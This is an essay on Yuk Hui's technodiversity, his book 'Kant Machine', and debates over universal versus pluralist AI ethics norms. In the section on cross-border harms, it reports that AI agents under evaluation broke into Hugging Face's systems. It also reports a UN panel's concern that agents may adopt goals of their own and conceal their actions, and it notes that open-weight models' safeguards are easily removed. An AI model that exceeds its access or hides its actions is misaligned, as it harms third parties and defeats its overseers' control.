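Hui's complaint is most convincing if it is about goals, because a system can adapt to local conditions everywhere and still serve aims that no local person chose. A cyberneticist could answer that feedback is local by nature, since a thermostat responds to the room it is in, but the thermostat still serves the same kind of goal in every room.

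### Biodiversity, noodiversity and technodiversity

In *For a Planetary Thinking*, Hui (2020) gives food delivery as an example of such a system. Customers order through an app, and a courier on a bicycle makes up for the algorithm's imperfections with his body. He risks a traffic accident to avoid a penalty for being late. Hui remarks that the courier suffers more when his bicycle is damaged than when his body is. Hui considers this a case of enframing, and thinks workers in every industry are now monitored and punished through data, much as they once were in factories.

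Hui thinks globalisation brought only a thin version of the diversity expected of it, because it separated culture from technology and "culture" came to mean customs, cuisines and rituals. By that definition, a city with restaurants from forty countries would count as diverse even if they all used the same delivery app.

He wants three kinds of diversity instead. Biodiversity depends on relations between humans and nonhumans in a particular place, which people maintain partly through their tools and customs. *Noodiversity*, from the Greek *nous*, or mind, is diversity of thought. Hui contrasts it with the *noosphere* of Pierre Teilhard de Chardin, a French Jesuit and palaeontologist who expected the technology enveloping the earth to converge in a single "super brain". In Hui's view, such a brain would spread one set of Western ideas across the planet, and this would be mistaken for universal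 love. He says the third kind, technodiversity, conditions the other two, because without it people have only one way of dealing with the world.

Farming illustrates the link between technodiversity and biodiversity. A district where everyone plants the same maize and sprays the same herbicide usually has fewer species than one with orchards, paddies and hedged pasture. But different technologies can also do the same damage, as when several kinds of fishing fleet overfish the same sea.

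The link with thought is less certain. Catholics and Protestants in sixteenth-century Europe used the same kind of printing press to attack each other's beliefs, so people can share a technology and still disagree about the most important things. The press did change how both sides argued, as Hui could reply, but that is a much smaller effect than making them think alike. Later in the essay he says that the three diversities depend on one another, which is more plausible than one of them conditioning the rest.

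Hui also says the task is to create diversity rather than preserve it. A government could protect a minority language or a traditional craft from AI without making AI itself more diverse. He wants people to keep their traditions but also to invent things that serve the places where they live.

### Rules, tradition and national champions

Hui doubts that regulation can do this. In a May 2026 interview with El País, reported in HumanXAI's *Yuk Hui and the Architecture of Algorithmic Control* (2026), he called the choice between regulating and deregulating a "false dilemma" because both sides accept the starting point. He noted that the time the couriers are allowed for a delivery within three kilometres gets shorter every year. HumanXAI suggests that a regulator could require rest breaks or limit algorithmic penalties. This would improve the job, but the company would still design the app to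 get as much as possible out of each minute.

By the same reasoning, a company that decides what its AI is for before adopting an ethics code has left the main decision out of the code.

Hui may underestimate how much rules can change what engineers build. In the 1970s, emission limits pushed American carmakers to fit catalytic converters. The limits did not change what cars are for, though, which is the kind of change Hui wants. He also said in the interview that regulation is important but "not enough", and most defenders of universal AI norms could agree with that.

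Hui does not expect tradition to supply the missing aims ready-made. He told Kunstkritikk in *Planetary Thinking* that it might sound ridiculous to ask how Confucian moral philosophy applies to sex robots, because Confucians never made technology a theme and the technologies they knew were so different from today's. He is also unimpressed by China's revival of *shanshui* ("mountain and water") landscape painting, which has inspired retreats for the very rich and competitions to design "shanshui cities".

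Hui hopes that the mismatch between old thought and new machines will produce something new. He borrows an image from Simondon, who described how salt crystals form in a saturated solution. Tension builds in the liquid until it crosses a threshold, and then a new structure spreads through it. The analogy does not indicate when the tension will cross that threshold. In Hui's own history of China, the tension has lasted for more than 150 years without producing a new structure.

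In 2020, Hui rejected the idea that technodiversity gives a government reason to back its own AI companies. Gardels had asked him what a Chinese cosmotechnics would look like, given that its main examples so far seemed to be gene-edited babies and the surveillance state. Hui replied that a better algorithm for China's social credit system, or better 5G, would still contribute to what he calls *mono-technology*, the single modern technological system that has spread across the planet. He was more interested in whether Chinese thought could lead to a different framework for what the West calls scientific progress.

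Hui's reason comes from Hegel's story of the lord and the bondsman. The bondsman works for the lord, who comes to depend on that work, and eventually their positions reverse. Hui thinks something similar has happened between the West and the countries that served as its factories and markets. Those countries sought recognition through labour and technology, and the West, alarmed at its own dependence, began to cut ties. But the reversal only changes who has power. If a Chinese company overtook an American one by building the same kind of AI, it would take over the lord's position without changing the technology.

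This answers the suspicion that technodiversity is Chinese nationalism in philosophical language. It also creates a problem for Hui, because China has had money, engineers, a rivalry with the West and an enormous philosophical tradition, and by his own account it still hasn't built the alternative. That suggests that intellectual heritage does not lead to different technology by itself, even in a rich country. Hui's verdict is also hard to apply to individual machines, because he judges a technology by the idea of progress behind it, and it is not obvious how to identify that idea in something like a phone mast.

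### *Kant Machine*

In *Kant Machine*, Hui (2026) turns from China to Immanuel Kant. He asks what could be called an intelligent machine, whether machines can be moral, and whether there is an algorithm for perpetual peace.

Roome (2026), in *Book Review: Yuk Hui, Kant Machine*, explains that Hui begins with two older ideas of a thinking machine. One is Cartesian and is followed by engineers who write explicit rules for computers. The other comes from the Scottish philosopher David Hume, who thought the mind learns by association, much as a neural network learns patterns from data. Kant took a middle path, arguing that knowledge needs both the material of the senses and a structure that the mind brings to it. Hui thinks Kant's view still helps explain how AI systems learn.

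Modern AI fits Kant's picture quite well. Designers fix the architecture of a transformer, the kind of neural network behind most language models, before it sees any data. The transformer then learns statistically within those limits, so, as Lee points out, it is neither purely Cartesian nor purely Humean.

Hui is less convincing when he argues that larger datasets do not automatically produce machines that know more. According to Erasmus University Rotterdam, he cites Jorge Luis Borges's story *Funes the Memorious*, about a man who cannot forget anything and so cannot generalise. Funes resembles a database more than a trained model. Current models solve many test problems that were not in their training data, which they could not do by memory alone.

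The second question leads Hui to the "Kant test". A machine passes the test that the mathematician Alan Turing proposed in 1950 if people who converse with it cannot tell it from a human. Hui asks instead whether a machine can give itself a moral law. He thinks its ability to imitate ethical conversation, which a moral version of Turing's test would measure, is beside the point. A shopkeeper who charges fair prices because he fears losing customers does the right thing, but for Kant he acts morally only if he does it because he recognises it as his duty. According to Erasmus University Rotterdam, Hui holds that a machine by definition cannot have moral autonomy, because it always follows rules that someone else has imposed on it.

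Reviewers disagree about how firmly Hui holds to this in the book. Roome reads him as showing that current systems sound fluent but lack the freedom that morality requires. Lee thinks Hui moves too quickly from recursion to reflection and from there to autonomy. In response, Lee uses Kant's example of a turnspit, a device for roasting meat that seems to move by itself once someone has wound it up. He argues that an AI system that learns to reduce its errors is still like the turnspit as long as someone else has decided what counts as an error. In the July interview, Hui took a position close to Lee's, saying that becoming organic does not mean becoming human.

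Turing described a procedure with judges and a result. The Kant test is not really a test in that sense, because nobody could observe whether a machine, or even a human being, had freely given itself a law. Kant admitted that experience can't establish with certainty a single case in which someone acted purely from duty.

Anyone who says that machines fail by definition faces a further difficulty. Parents and teachers give children values that the children did not choose, and most people think those children can grow up to be moral agents. Kant could explain this because he believed that human freedom lies outside the chain of natural causes. Readers who don't share that belief need another reason why training disqualifies a machine but upbringing doesn't disqualify a person.

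Hui uses the Kant test against AI *alignment*, the effort to make AI systems follow human intentions or norms. He calls alignment the wrong question, partly because machines lack moral autonomy. But alignment researchers don't have to claim that a machine is moral. A trainer can teach a guide dog to stop at a kerb even though the dog lacks moral autonomy. Sanwoolu (2025) argues in *Kantian deontology for AI* that alignment is possible within Kant's framework even if AI systems are not moral agents.

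Hui's other objection is much better. Norms differ between cultures and even within one country, so it is unclear whose norms a machine should follow. Lee agrees that alignment is political, because some people and institutions decide a system's objectives and others have to live with the result. He adds that appeals to national values treat divided communities as if they agreed. These points make alignment a difficult question, but not the wrong one, because someone still has to decide what the system will do.

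Hui concludes that people should not outsource judgement to machines, whether weapons that select targets or chatbots that tell users what they want to hear. Roome shares the worry, but thinks the book makes moral reasoning too solitary. People learn judgement slowly, from one another, through shared practices, and an overworked chaplain or teacher can lose it by letting a fluent system do the difficult thinking. The gap is surprising because Hui carefully describes how Confucians maintained their morality through ritual.

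The last part of the book returns to Kant's *Toward Perpetual Peace* (1795). Hui has reason to think the subject is urgent. In the July interview, he recalled Henri Bergson saying in 1914 that Germany had gone from a land of poetry to a land of machines without maturing. Hui saw a parallel in 2017, when Silicon Valley and China both accelerated their AI plans and Vladimir Putin said that whoever controls AI will control the world.

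Hui says that an AI system could not work out the terms of a lasting peace. According to Roome, he argues that politics involves a "conflict of universals", in which each side believes that its own principles hold for everyone, and that no algorithm can arbitrate between them. An algorithm that optimises must be given a goal, and the goal is what the two sides are fighting about. Hui does not want to abolish the conflict. He writes that "conflicts are necessary, but wars are not unavoidable".

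This rules out a machine that dictates peace, but not more modest uses, such as a system that helps inspectors monitor a ceasefire both sides have signed. Lee finds Hui's positive proposal more persuasive than the rest of the book. Hui describes peace as a recursive process, in which people keep revising their political order through negotiation, trade, law and hospitality. As Lee notes, Hui specifies no computation that would do any of this, so "algorithm" is only a figure of speech.

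### A critic of universals who relies on Kant

Kant's moral law tells people to act only on principles that they could want everyone to follow, and Kant held that it binds every rational being. Hui has spent a decade criticising Europeans for treating their own ideas as universal, so it is fair to ask whether he can consistently use this one.

In a passage that Roome quotes, Hui calls the Kantian test "the only veritable test", which suggests that he accepts Kant's standard himself. He could say that he only borrows it to show that machines fall short of it, but people don't usually describe a borrowed premise that way.

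A better defence draws on what Kant called *reflective judgment*. Someone who judges reflectively starts with a particular case and looks for a rule that fits it, whereas a customs officer with a table of tariffs already has a rule and applies it to each crate. Hui could say that he objects to universals that one side fixes in advance, but not to universals that people look for together. This would fit his view of peace and his rejection of relativism. He told Perera and Koh that he rejects relativism because a state that abuses women could excuse the abuse as part of its culture. He admitted that he had not resolved how to avoid both universalism and relativism.

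However, Kant discussed reflective judgment mainly in connection with beauty and living things. He believed that reason supplies the moral law independently of experience, and that people therefore do not discover it by comparing cases. So this defence suits Hui's chapter on peace better than it suits the Kant test.

The best reply comes from the idea of self-legislation itself. For Kant, a person who obeys a rule only because someone stronger imposed it is not acting morally, even if the rule is good. So Hui can accept that a norm is true for everyone and still object when companies in California or officials in Brussels impose it on everyone.

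This is a good reply, but it concedes much to Hui's opponents. Many of them claim only that some norms hold for everyone, and a Kantian has to agree. Hui could still criticise how those norms spread and who writes them.

He would also have to explain why self-legislation is the measure of morality in every tradition. He told Gardels that for the ancient Chinese, morality meant appreciating the kindness of heaven and earth rather than being obliged to follow rules. Someone who holds that view has little reason to ask whether a machine can give itself a law, and might instead ask whether it can be grateful.

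### What a different AI would be

The most common complaint about technodiversity is that nobody can say what it would look like. HumanXAI makes a practical version of this complaint, asking who would build the alternative and how it would compete with platforms that have billions in capital. Hui concedes part of the point, telling Perera and Koh that his idea is "not yet a solution". When people joke that he wants "Daoist robots", he treats the joke as an invitation to think.

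Hui needs to give some way of recognising a different AI, because otherwise a company could relabel an old product and call it technodiversity. It would be unfair to demand a detailed design from him, since people who wanted an alternative to absolute monarchy did not need to draft a constitution first.

Hui's own suggestions are mostly directions for inquiry, and none describes a system that an engineer could start building. In the 2020 essay he called for an "epistemological diplomacy", led by scholars and intellectuals rather than diplomats, and for universities that do more than train talent for industry. In a September 2025 interview with Artforum, quoted in HOLO's *Yuk Hui Yearns for Substance over Spectacle in Digital Art* (2025), he set technodiversity against Silicon Valley's transhumanism, the ambition to overcome human limits through technology, and warned that people are losing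 their imagination. He has also asked how art could transform technology, after a century in which critics mostly asked how technology transforms art.

Hui was more specific about the Amazon rainforest. In 2023 a Brazilian organisation approached him about a project on technodiversity, while Elon Musk's Starlink satellites were bringing the internet to Indigenous communities in the rainforest. These communities could now shop on Amazon.com, and Hui asked whether they might have other social networks and other forms of community organisation. In the El País interview he again proposed different social networks, along with technology that helps local communities with their work. He at least identifies a place, some users and a need, but he does not explain how the network would work, and the people concerned may prefer the ordinary internet.

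The Dutch Research Council has since given Hui €1.5 million for the project "Technodiversity: A New Lens on AI". According to Erasmus University Rotterdam's *Professor Yuk Hui Awarded NWO Vici Grant*, the project will study the history of AI, the political economy of automation, and approaches to technology from outside Western thought. It aims to develop a philosophical and political framework, so it may clarify what a different AI would be without building one.

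Other critics share the diagnosis and have the same difficulty with design. *Pluralising Technology* (González Senosiain, 2026) describes recent lectures by the Colombian anthropologist Arturo Escobar, who also connects AI with a calculating view of the world and with the idea that there is only one kind of progress. Escobar comes from the Cauca valley, where in his view the sugar industry's progress and the destruction of the land were the same process. For González Senosiain, this raises the questions of what counts as progress in AI, who measures it and who bears the burdens. A community could ask these questions about any proposed data centre, though the answers would more readily help it decide what to refuse than what to build.

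Mikael Brunila makes the most technical proposal. In an essay described by the editors of e-flux Journal's issue 151 (2025), he suggests breaking up AI through open models, new forms of cryptography and federated learning. In federated learning, many computers train a shared model together while each keeps its own data, so no company has to collect all the data in one place. Engineers can already do this. Brunila's proposal would spread control over AI, much as a courier-owned cooperative would spread control over a delivery app. But many owners could run the same model for the same purposes, and Hui would presumably still call that mono-technology.

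Lee's account of neural networks suggests that the choices developers make before training are a more promising place to look, though he does not offer it as a design for technodiversity. Developers choose how the model will divide up its data, what they will train it to do and how they will measure error. People with a different idea of knowledge could make these choices differently, whereas a government that adjusts a finished model's answers to suit local values leaves most of them unchanged.

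Suppose a hospital trains two diagnostic models. One learns to name the disease a Western physician would find. The other learns to recognise the imbalances a traditional Chinese doctor looks for, and its training counts an answer as wrong if such a doctor would reject it. The models would need different observations and recommend different treatments. The second model is a reasonable candidate for a different AI, and engineers could build it with existing tools.

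Hui might not accept the second model as an example of technodiversity. Both models would run on the same kind of chip and learn by the same mathematics, and he often describes the trouble with modern technology as the attempt to make everything calculable. If calculation itself is the problem, no digital computer can be the alternative, and technodiversity requires something other than AI. If the problem is who decides what to calculate and why, the second model counts, and many others might too. The hospital would still have to find out whether either model helped its patients recover, and it could use the same measure for both.

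## The case for universal AI norms

The hospital's patients could suffer some of the same wrongs under either model. The model might recommend a harmful treatment, or the hospital might pass records to the police without asking the patients. Defenders of universal AI norms start from wrongs like these. They don't need to answer Hui's question of what AI is for to argue that some things should not happen to anyone. They make a moral argument about rights, a practical one about harms that cross borders, and an empirical one about how much people already agree.

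### Rights against one's own authorities

A human right belongs to a person, who can claim it against anyone, including the officials, clergy and elders of her own community. The people who speak for a culture are usually those with power. If the rules for AI vary from culture to culture, they will therefore tend to depend on what powerful people say their culture requires, which can endanger members of that culture.

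When Zhang Zhidong rejected personal liberty in 1898, he was a governor-general whose own authority came from the emperor. Five years later Yan Fu, also Chinese, published a translation of John Stuart Mill's *On Liberty*. A foreigner who wanted to respect "the Chinese view" of liberty would have had to choose between them, and deferring to Zhang, the governor-general, would have been easier.

AI makes it easier for governments to watch people. A government that wanted to watch every household once needed an informant on every street, but facial recognition cameras can now do much of that work. In its 2021 recommendation, UNESCO called for research and innovation to anchor AI in human rights and fundamental freedoms. According to IPS's *UNESCO Member States Adopt Recommended Ethics for AI* (2021), the recommendation rules out using AI for mass surveillance or for "social scoring", rating people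 on their conduct and treating them according to the score.

Technodiversity would be open to abuse if a government could defend a surveillance network as its own cosmotechnics. Hui rejects relativism, so he does not allow this defense. But he needs a standard for condemning such a network, and human rights are an obvious candidate.

Critics have long objected that human rights are a local product too, though where an idea came from does not determine whether it is right. In 1947, while the United Nations was drafting the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, the executive board of the American Anthropological Association warned against a declaration that expressed only the values of Western Europe and America. The association changed its position and adopted a declaration supporting human rights in 1999.

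A harder problem for the universalist is that somebody also has to speak for humanity. Colonial governments often claimed to be rescuing people from their own chiefs and priests, and a company in California that writes rules for everyone is not obviously a safer judge than a ministry in Beijing. So the argument supports rights that individuals can use against any authority, including a global one that claims to act for everyone.

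Rights also leave much of Hui's question unanswered. The Universal Declaration includes a right to rest and to reasonable working hours, which might give Hui's couriers shorter shifts without changing what the delivery app is for.

### Harms that cross borders

The practical argument does not depend on any theory of rights. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) point out in the second *International AI Safety Report* that people often use AI systems outside the country where they were built, so harm may occur where the developer's regulator has no authority. Firms can also move to wherever the rules are loosest.

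Open-weight models make the problem worse because their developers publish the weights, the numbers learned in training, so anyone can download and run the models. Bengio and colleagues note that users can remove the safeguards of an open-weight model more easily than those of a closed one, and that nobody can recall the copies. If one developer published a model that helped people make a pathogen, no other country could undo the release, however strict its own rules were.

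A few holdouts can account for most of the risk that remains under a rule. As a hypothetical example, suppose 20 developers could each release a dangerous model, independently of one another, and each has a 10% chance of doing so each year. The chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%. Suppose a rule cuts the chance to 0.1% for every developer it binds. If it binds 18 of them, the overall chance falls to about 20%. If it binds all 20, the chance falls to about 2%.

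A rule that binds only some developers can therefore still reduce risk, and in this example it removes most of it. But the two developers outside the rule would keep the overall chance at 19% or more, however strict the rule became for the other 18. Competition could make things worse if those two drew customers and staff away from the rest.

An AI failure can spread beyond the company responsible. In the summer of 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), by the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, a UN body of 40 experts, warns that a local failure could spread across national boundaries. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University in Beijing also discussed the incident in an essay for the university's Center for International Security and Strategy,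 citing reports that an open model from the Chinese company Zhipu AI helped bring the agents under control.

The incident is only partial evidence for global rules. The panel's immediate lesson was that people had overlooked basic cybersecurity, which a national regulator could require on its own. The panel was more worried that current training methods can lead agents to adopt goals of their own and conceal what they do. If so, this could happen in any country where developers use these methods.

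For now, the practical argument for universal norms may need only two countries. Bengio and colleagues report that 64.5% of the notable AI models of 2024 came from the United States and 24.2% from China, so a rule that bound developers in both would have covered nearly nine in ten. Such a rule would be universal in the sense of being imposed on everyone else, who would have had no part in writing it. Even these two countries have barely been talking. *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (Xiao, 2026) notes that Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed in May 2026 to start an intergovernmental dialogue on AI, two years after the last official one.

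Shared rules also have drawbacks. Bengio and colleagues mention lost sovereignty, fewer regulatory experiments and less freedom to fit rules to a country's culture. These drawbacks are worth accepting when one careless developer can endanger everyone, as with pathogens, but they are much harder to justify when the harm stays local, as when a chatbot in Seoul addresses an elderly user too casually.

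Hui could accept this argument and keep most of his position if ethical pluralists are right that countries can agree on a rule for different reasons.

### Counting principles and signatures

The empirical argument is that people from different traditions already agree on a good deal. Its best-known early evidence comes from Jobin, Ienca and Vayena (2019), who coded the text of 84 documents setting out principles for ethical AI and sorted the principles they found into eleven groups. No principle appeared in every document, but five appeared in more than half.

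| Principle | Documents out of 84 | Some of the terms that counted towards it |
|---|---|---|
| Transparency | 73 | Explainability, disclosure, communication |
| Justice and fairness | 68 | Equality, diversity, lack of bias, redress |
| Non-maleficence (avoiding harm) | 60 | Safety, security, prevention |
| Responsibility | 60 | Accountability, liability |
| Privacy | 47 | Personal or private information |

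Some of this agreement comes from how the researchers grouped the terms. A company promising unbiased software and a campaign group demanding redress for victims of biased software would both count towards "justice and fairness", although they want different things.

The sample was also lopsided. Twenty of the documents came from the United States and 14 from the United Kingdom, together 40% of the total. None came from an issuer in China, and African and South American countries were represented only through international organisations. RealKM (2019) noted that the Beijing AI Principles, which leading Chinese institutes and companies published too late for the survey, seemed consistent with all eleven groups. This gives the universalist case a little support, but the Principles are only one document.

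Architecture & Governance's *Researchers Measure Global Consensus Over the Ethical Use of AI* describes a later, broader review of 200 documents from 2014 to 2022, drawn from 37 countries on six continents. The review included only texts in English, Portuguese, French, German and Spanish. People write in these languages far beyond Europe, but the review would have missed any guideline that existed only in Chinese, Arabic or Swahili.

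UNESCO's recommendation has a much broader base than either survey. Computer Weekly's *Unesco member states adopt AI ethics recommendation* reports that all 193 member states, including China, adopted it on 25 November 2021. The United States, home to most of the leading AI companies, was not a member at the time.

According to UNESCO's *Final Report of the Rapporteur* (2021), the organisation asked for comments on a draft in September 2020, and 48 member states, about a quarter of the total, had replied by the end of the year. Some proposed specific changes, and officials spent two months working through the replies before governments met to negotiate. The new draft contained four values, ten principles and eleven policy areas. The states that didn't comment at that stage may have agreed with the draft or simply not minded it. The final text was voluntary, which made it easier to accept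 unanimously.

### Scientists from China and the West

Joint statements by scientists are more specific. In October 2023, Andrew Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin of Tsinghua University started the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) with Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, and Stuart Russell of Berkeley. According to IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks*, participants in the first four meetings called for global action in Oxford, recommended red lines for AI development in Beijing, described AI safety as a "global public good" in Venice, and addressed the risk of misaligned AI in Shanghai. In *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*, Gardels compared the Venice meeting to the 1955 manifesto in which Albert Einstein and Bertrand Russell called on scientists from East and West to warn of nuclear war.

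The fifth meeting took place in London in April 2026. Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026) reports the signatories' warning that within a year, people with minimal technical capacity would be able to carry out some state-level cyberattacks. The signatories wanted governments and developers to agree on thresholds of cyber capability. A legal compact, rather than a voluntary promise, would require any model that crossed a threshold to be tested before release, and might require its developer to delay the release.

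They also called for mandatory screening by companies that make DNA to order. Holdouts matter here too, because someone who wanted a dangerous sequence would look for a company that did not screen.

The agreement is real and detailed, but it is less clear that it spans different traditions. The signatories speak for themselves, not for their governments, and many of them belong to one profession. Yao, for example, earned both his doctorates in the United States. Hui believes that modern technology carries its own assumptions, so he would expect the people who build it to agree with one another.

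But the Chinese scientists also had worries of their own. Carnegie Endowment (2025) traces Chinese interest in AI safety to a small group of scientists in the late 2010s. International forums, including the 2023 AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in England, later helped make AI safety a legitimate policy subject in China. MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) quotes the safety institute that China founded in 2025 as calling AI governance "vital to the future of humanity". MIRI is an American organisation that campaigns on the dangers of superintelligence, so it has reason to look for encouraging statements.

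Twenty-nine countries, including China but not the United States, nominated advisers for the 2026 *International AI Safety Report*, as did the EU, the OECD and the UN. The advisers gave only technical feedback and the report endorses no policy, so it is evidence of cooperation on the facts rather than agreement on norms.

The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI is more representative, with members from all five UN regions. Its *Preliminary Report*, published in July 2026, warned above all that current safeguards cannot keep pace with AI's capabilities. According to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026), the panel was also concerned that governments rely on evidence that does not always reflect local realities. This is close to Hui's complaint about locality, though the panel wants better evidence, while Hui wants different technology.

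These bodies are less independent of one another than they look. Bengio helped found the dialogues, chairs the *International AI Safety Report* and co-chairs the UN panel. He may well be right, but three endorsements from overlapping groups are weaker evidence than three from independent ones.

### Whether shared words have shared meanings

The standard objection to the empirical argument is that people can agree on a word and mean different things by it. Jobin and colleagues raised it about their own results. When issuers called for transparency, some wanted developers to disclose source code and others wanted them to disclose the limits of their systems. Issuers who wanted AI to do good disagreed about whom it should benefit, with answers ranging from customers to "all sentient creatures". Some recommendations conflicted outright. For example, developers who collect larger and more diverse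 datasets to reduce bias will find it harder to give people control over their own data.

A definition can also win agreement by leaving out whatever people might argue about. Salvaggio (2026), in *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, objects that the panel's consensus definition of AI omits the people who develop and train it. He thinks policies that rely on the definition will omit them too.

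Even the statement the London scientists signed differs slightly between English and Chinese. Tsinghua University's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026) includes the English statement and its official Chinese translation. The English footnote on "non-state actors" covers non-governmental entities with the intent and capacity to misuse AI, while the Chinese footnote defines them as actors without government authorisation. A private hacking firm working for a state would fit the English definition but not the Chinese one, and such firms are among the hardest cases in cybersecurity.

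A universalist can reply that the objection combines two complaints that do not fit together well. If most of the guidelines in the 2019 survey came from rich and mainly Western countries, then their disagreements about fairness and transparency are mostly within one part of the world. These disagreements show that fairness is a difficult idea, but they are poor evidence that cultures are divided over it. The gaps in the sample are a reason to ask people in Lagos or La Paz what they think, without assuming that they would disagree.

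Universalists can also point out that people agree more easily on harms than on ideals. In the 2019 survey, references to avoiding harm were 1.5 times as common as references to doing good. Two people with different ideas of a fair society can both want DNA companies to screen their orders. The mismatch in the London footnotes is a problem, but lawyers could find and fix it, and it does not affect what a screening company would have to do. How well this approach works for other rules depends on what they require and which governments refuse to sign.

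Vague promises can be useful too, because citizens can quote them. In 1975 the Soviet Union signed the Helsinki Accords, which included a commitment to respect human rights. The following year the physicist Yuri Orlov and other dissidents founded a group in Moscow to report violations. The signature did not keep Orlov out of prison, but it let him accuse the government of breaking its word. Citizens of states that adopted UNESCO's text could make the same accusation about mass surveillance. IPS notes that some of those states are known to practise it.

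This reply is in tension with the moral argument. If officials cannot be trusted to speak for their culture, then the votes of 193 governments are weak evidence of what people in those cultures believe. A universalist can concede that and rely less on how many governments agreed. A right against mass surveillance would matter most in a country whose government refused to recognise it, and a pathogen would be just as dangerous to people who had never agreed on any norms.

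## Shared rules resting on different traditions

In 1947, American anthropologists were warning against a purely Western declaration of human rights, and UNESCO was asking philosophers what a declaration could rest on. One of the philosophers, the French Catholic Jacques Maritain, passed on a story about people with violently opposed ideologies who said they had agreed on a list of rights on condition that nobody asked them why.

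Ethical pluralists think people can build shared rules for AI on this kind of agreement, without expecting everyone to draw their reasons from the same tradition.

### Agreement without a common foundation

The American philosopher John Rawls (1921–2002) gave the idea its best-known form. In *Political Liberalism* (1993), he asked how a democracy can remain stable when its citizens hold religious and philosophical views that free discussion will never reconcile. He answered that they can all support the same political principles, each for reasons drawn from their own view. A Catholic might support freedom of worship because she thinks forced faith is worthless, and a utilitarian because persecution causes misery. Rawls called this an *overlapping consensus*.

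He contrasted an overlapping consensus with a *modus vivendi*, a truce between parties who would each prefer to win. He thought Catholics and Protestants in sixteenth-century Europe tolerated each other on those terms, since either side would have imposed its faith if it had become strong enough. In an overlapping consensus, a group that gains power has no reason to drop the principle, because its own beliefs still support it. An AI agreement that the United States and China kept only while neither was ahead would be a modus vivendi.

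Rawls was writing about citizens who already share a constitution. The Canadian philosopher Charles Taylor extended the idea to the whole world in a 1996 paper on what he called an "unforced consensus" on human rights. Taylor pointed out that the Western idea of a right combines a norm of conduct with a justification and a legal form. In the case of torture, the norm is the ban, the justification is human dignity, and the legal form lets a victim take the torturer to court. People elsewhere could accept the ban without that justification or legal form. His main example was a group of reform-minded Buddhists in Thailand, who defended democracy and human rights by appealing to non-violence and to each person's responsibility for their own enlightenment.

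Taylor did not think agreement on norms was enough in the long run. People who share a norm but don't know why the others accept it will struggle to settle disputes about new cases, so he hoped they would go on to learn one another's reasons. His concern applies to AI, which produces new cases all the time.

### One rule, two justifications

Suppose a bank wants to use an AI model to decide who gets a loan, and a rule forbids models that deepen prejudice against an ethnic minority. A defender of individual rights can support the rule because every applicant has a claim to equal treatment.

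An article from United Nations University offers a Buddhist argument against AI bias. Buddhists hold that ordinary life is unsatisfactory in a way their practice aims to end. Social prejudice contributes to this, so a model that deepens prejudice works against their practice. The argument does not depend on any claim about rights. Younas (2025), in *Toward a Cultural Co-Genesis of AI Ethics*, suggests that Confucians could also arrive at fairness through social harmony, and Muslims through divine justice, but he only asserts this in passing.

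The rights-based and Buddhist justifications lead to the same judgment in ordinary cases but can lead to different ones in unusual cases. On the Buddhist argument, a model is biased if its results deepen prejudice. A bank that gave minority applicants a few extra points might pass that test, but some defenders of individual rights would object that it treated the other applicants unequally.

Charles Ess, a philosopher at the University of Oslo, thinks pluralists should expect such differences and make room for them. In *Interpretative Pros Hen Pluralism*, Ess (2020) defends a view named after the Greek for "towards one". The idea comes from Aristotle, who noticed that "healthy" has several meanings that all refer to health. In *East–West Perspectives on Privacy, Ethical Pluralism and Global Information Ethics*, Ess explains that a diet is healthy because it contributes to health, while good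 kidney function is healthy because it reflects health. By contrast, the animal and the baseball bat share only the name "bat". Ess thinks a norm such as privacy can work like "healthy", so that cultures apply it differently but still refer to the same thing.

This goes further than Rawls, who let people's reasons vary but expected them to support the same principles. (Ess also associates Rawls's consensus with groups who live side by side in grudging tolerance, which is unfair, since Rawls introduced the idea as an alternative to that.)

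Ess's main example is data protection. He says Western laws protect an autonomous individual who takes part in democratic government. Confucians think the self consists of its relationships, and Ess connects this view with the more limited protections that were emerging in China and Hong Kong. He reads both sets of laws as protecting privacy, though to different degrees and for different reasons.

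The example supports his argument less than it seems to, because he also reports that the main justification for the Asian laws was economic: data protection was good for online commerce, which was growing. That reason does not depend on Confucian ideas. A government that protected data only for the sake of trade might stop if surveillance became more valuable to it, which is the weakness Rawls saw in a modus vivendi.

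### When difference becomes an excuse

Someone still has to judge whether a practice interprets a shared norm differently or violates it. Ess leaves this judgment to *phronesis*, Aristotle's word for practical wisdom, which people develop through practice and examples. He compares it to the skill of the ship's pilot in Plato, who knows what he can attempt and corrects his mistakes. But experienced people can disagree about such cases, and a government that spies on its citizens can always claim to be interpreting privacy in its own way.

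The philosopher Pak-Hang Wong has challenged pluralists on this point for years. In 2009 he objected that norms with a different justification in each culture may become too "thin" to have any moral content. If "respect privacy" is compatible with reading everyone's messages, for example, people who accept it agree only on the wording.

ÓhÉigeartaigh, Whittlestone and colleagues (2020) replied to this objection in *Overcoming Barriers to Cross-cultural Cooperation in AI Ethics and Governance*. They hold that countries can cooperate on AI by agreeing on practice, without first agreeing on principles. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein had used the term "incompletely theorized agreement" for agreement about particular cases between people who disagree about fundamentals. Against Wong, they argue that a norm is more robust when several traditions support it for their own reasons. They agree with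 him that it would be worrying if those reasons had little moral content, or if one culture used practical arguments to force its values on another.

The argument about robustness needs a qualification. If each country has several reasons to keep a rule, it can lose one and still keep the rule. But if each country has only one reason, and a single holdout can ruin the rule, the agreement depends on every one of those reasons surviving, so having many different justifications could make it more fragile.

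ÓhÉigeartaigh and colleagues also think people exaggerate how much East and West disagree. China's social credit system was a collection of separate schemes, but Western commentators often described it as a single score for all 1.4 billion citizens. In November 2019, China's Ministry of Public Security banned 100 apps for failing to meet data privacy standards. The ban is good evidence that Chinese officials care about protecting people's data from companies, but it isn't evidence that they want to protect it from the state, which is the main disagreement about surveillance.

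Another of their examples is the treaty banning nuclear weapons, which countries could not have agreed on if they had first needed a consensus on fundamental ethics. That is true, but no country with nuclear weapons has joined the treaty, and the obstacle was conflicting interests rather than different moral foundations.

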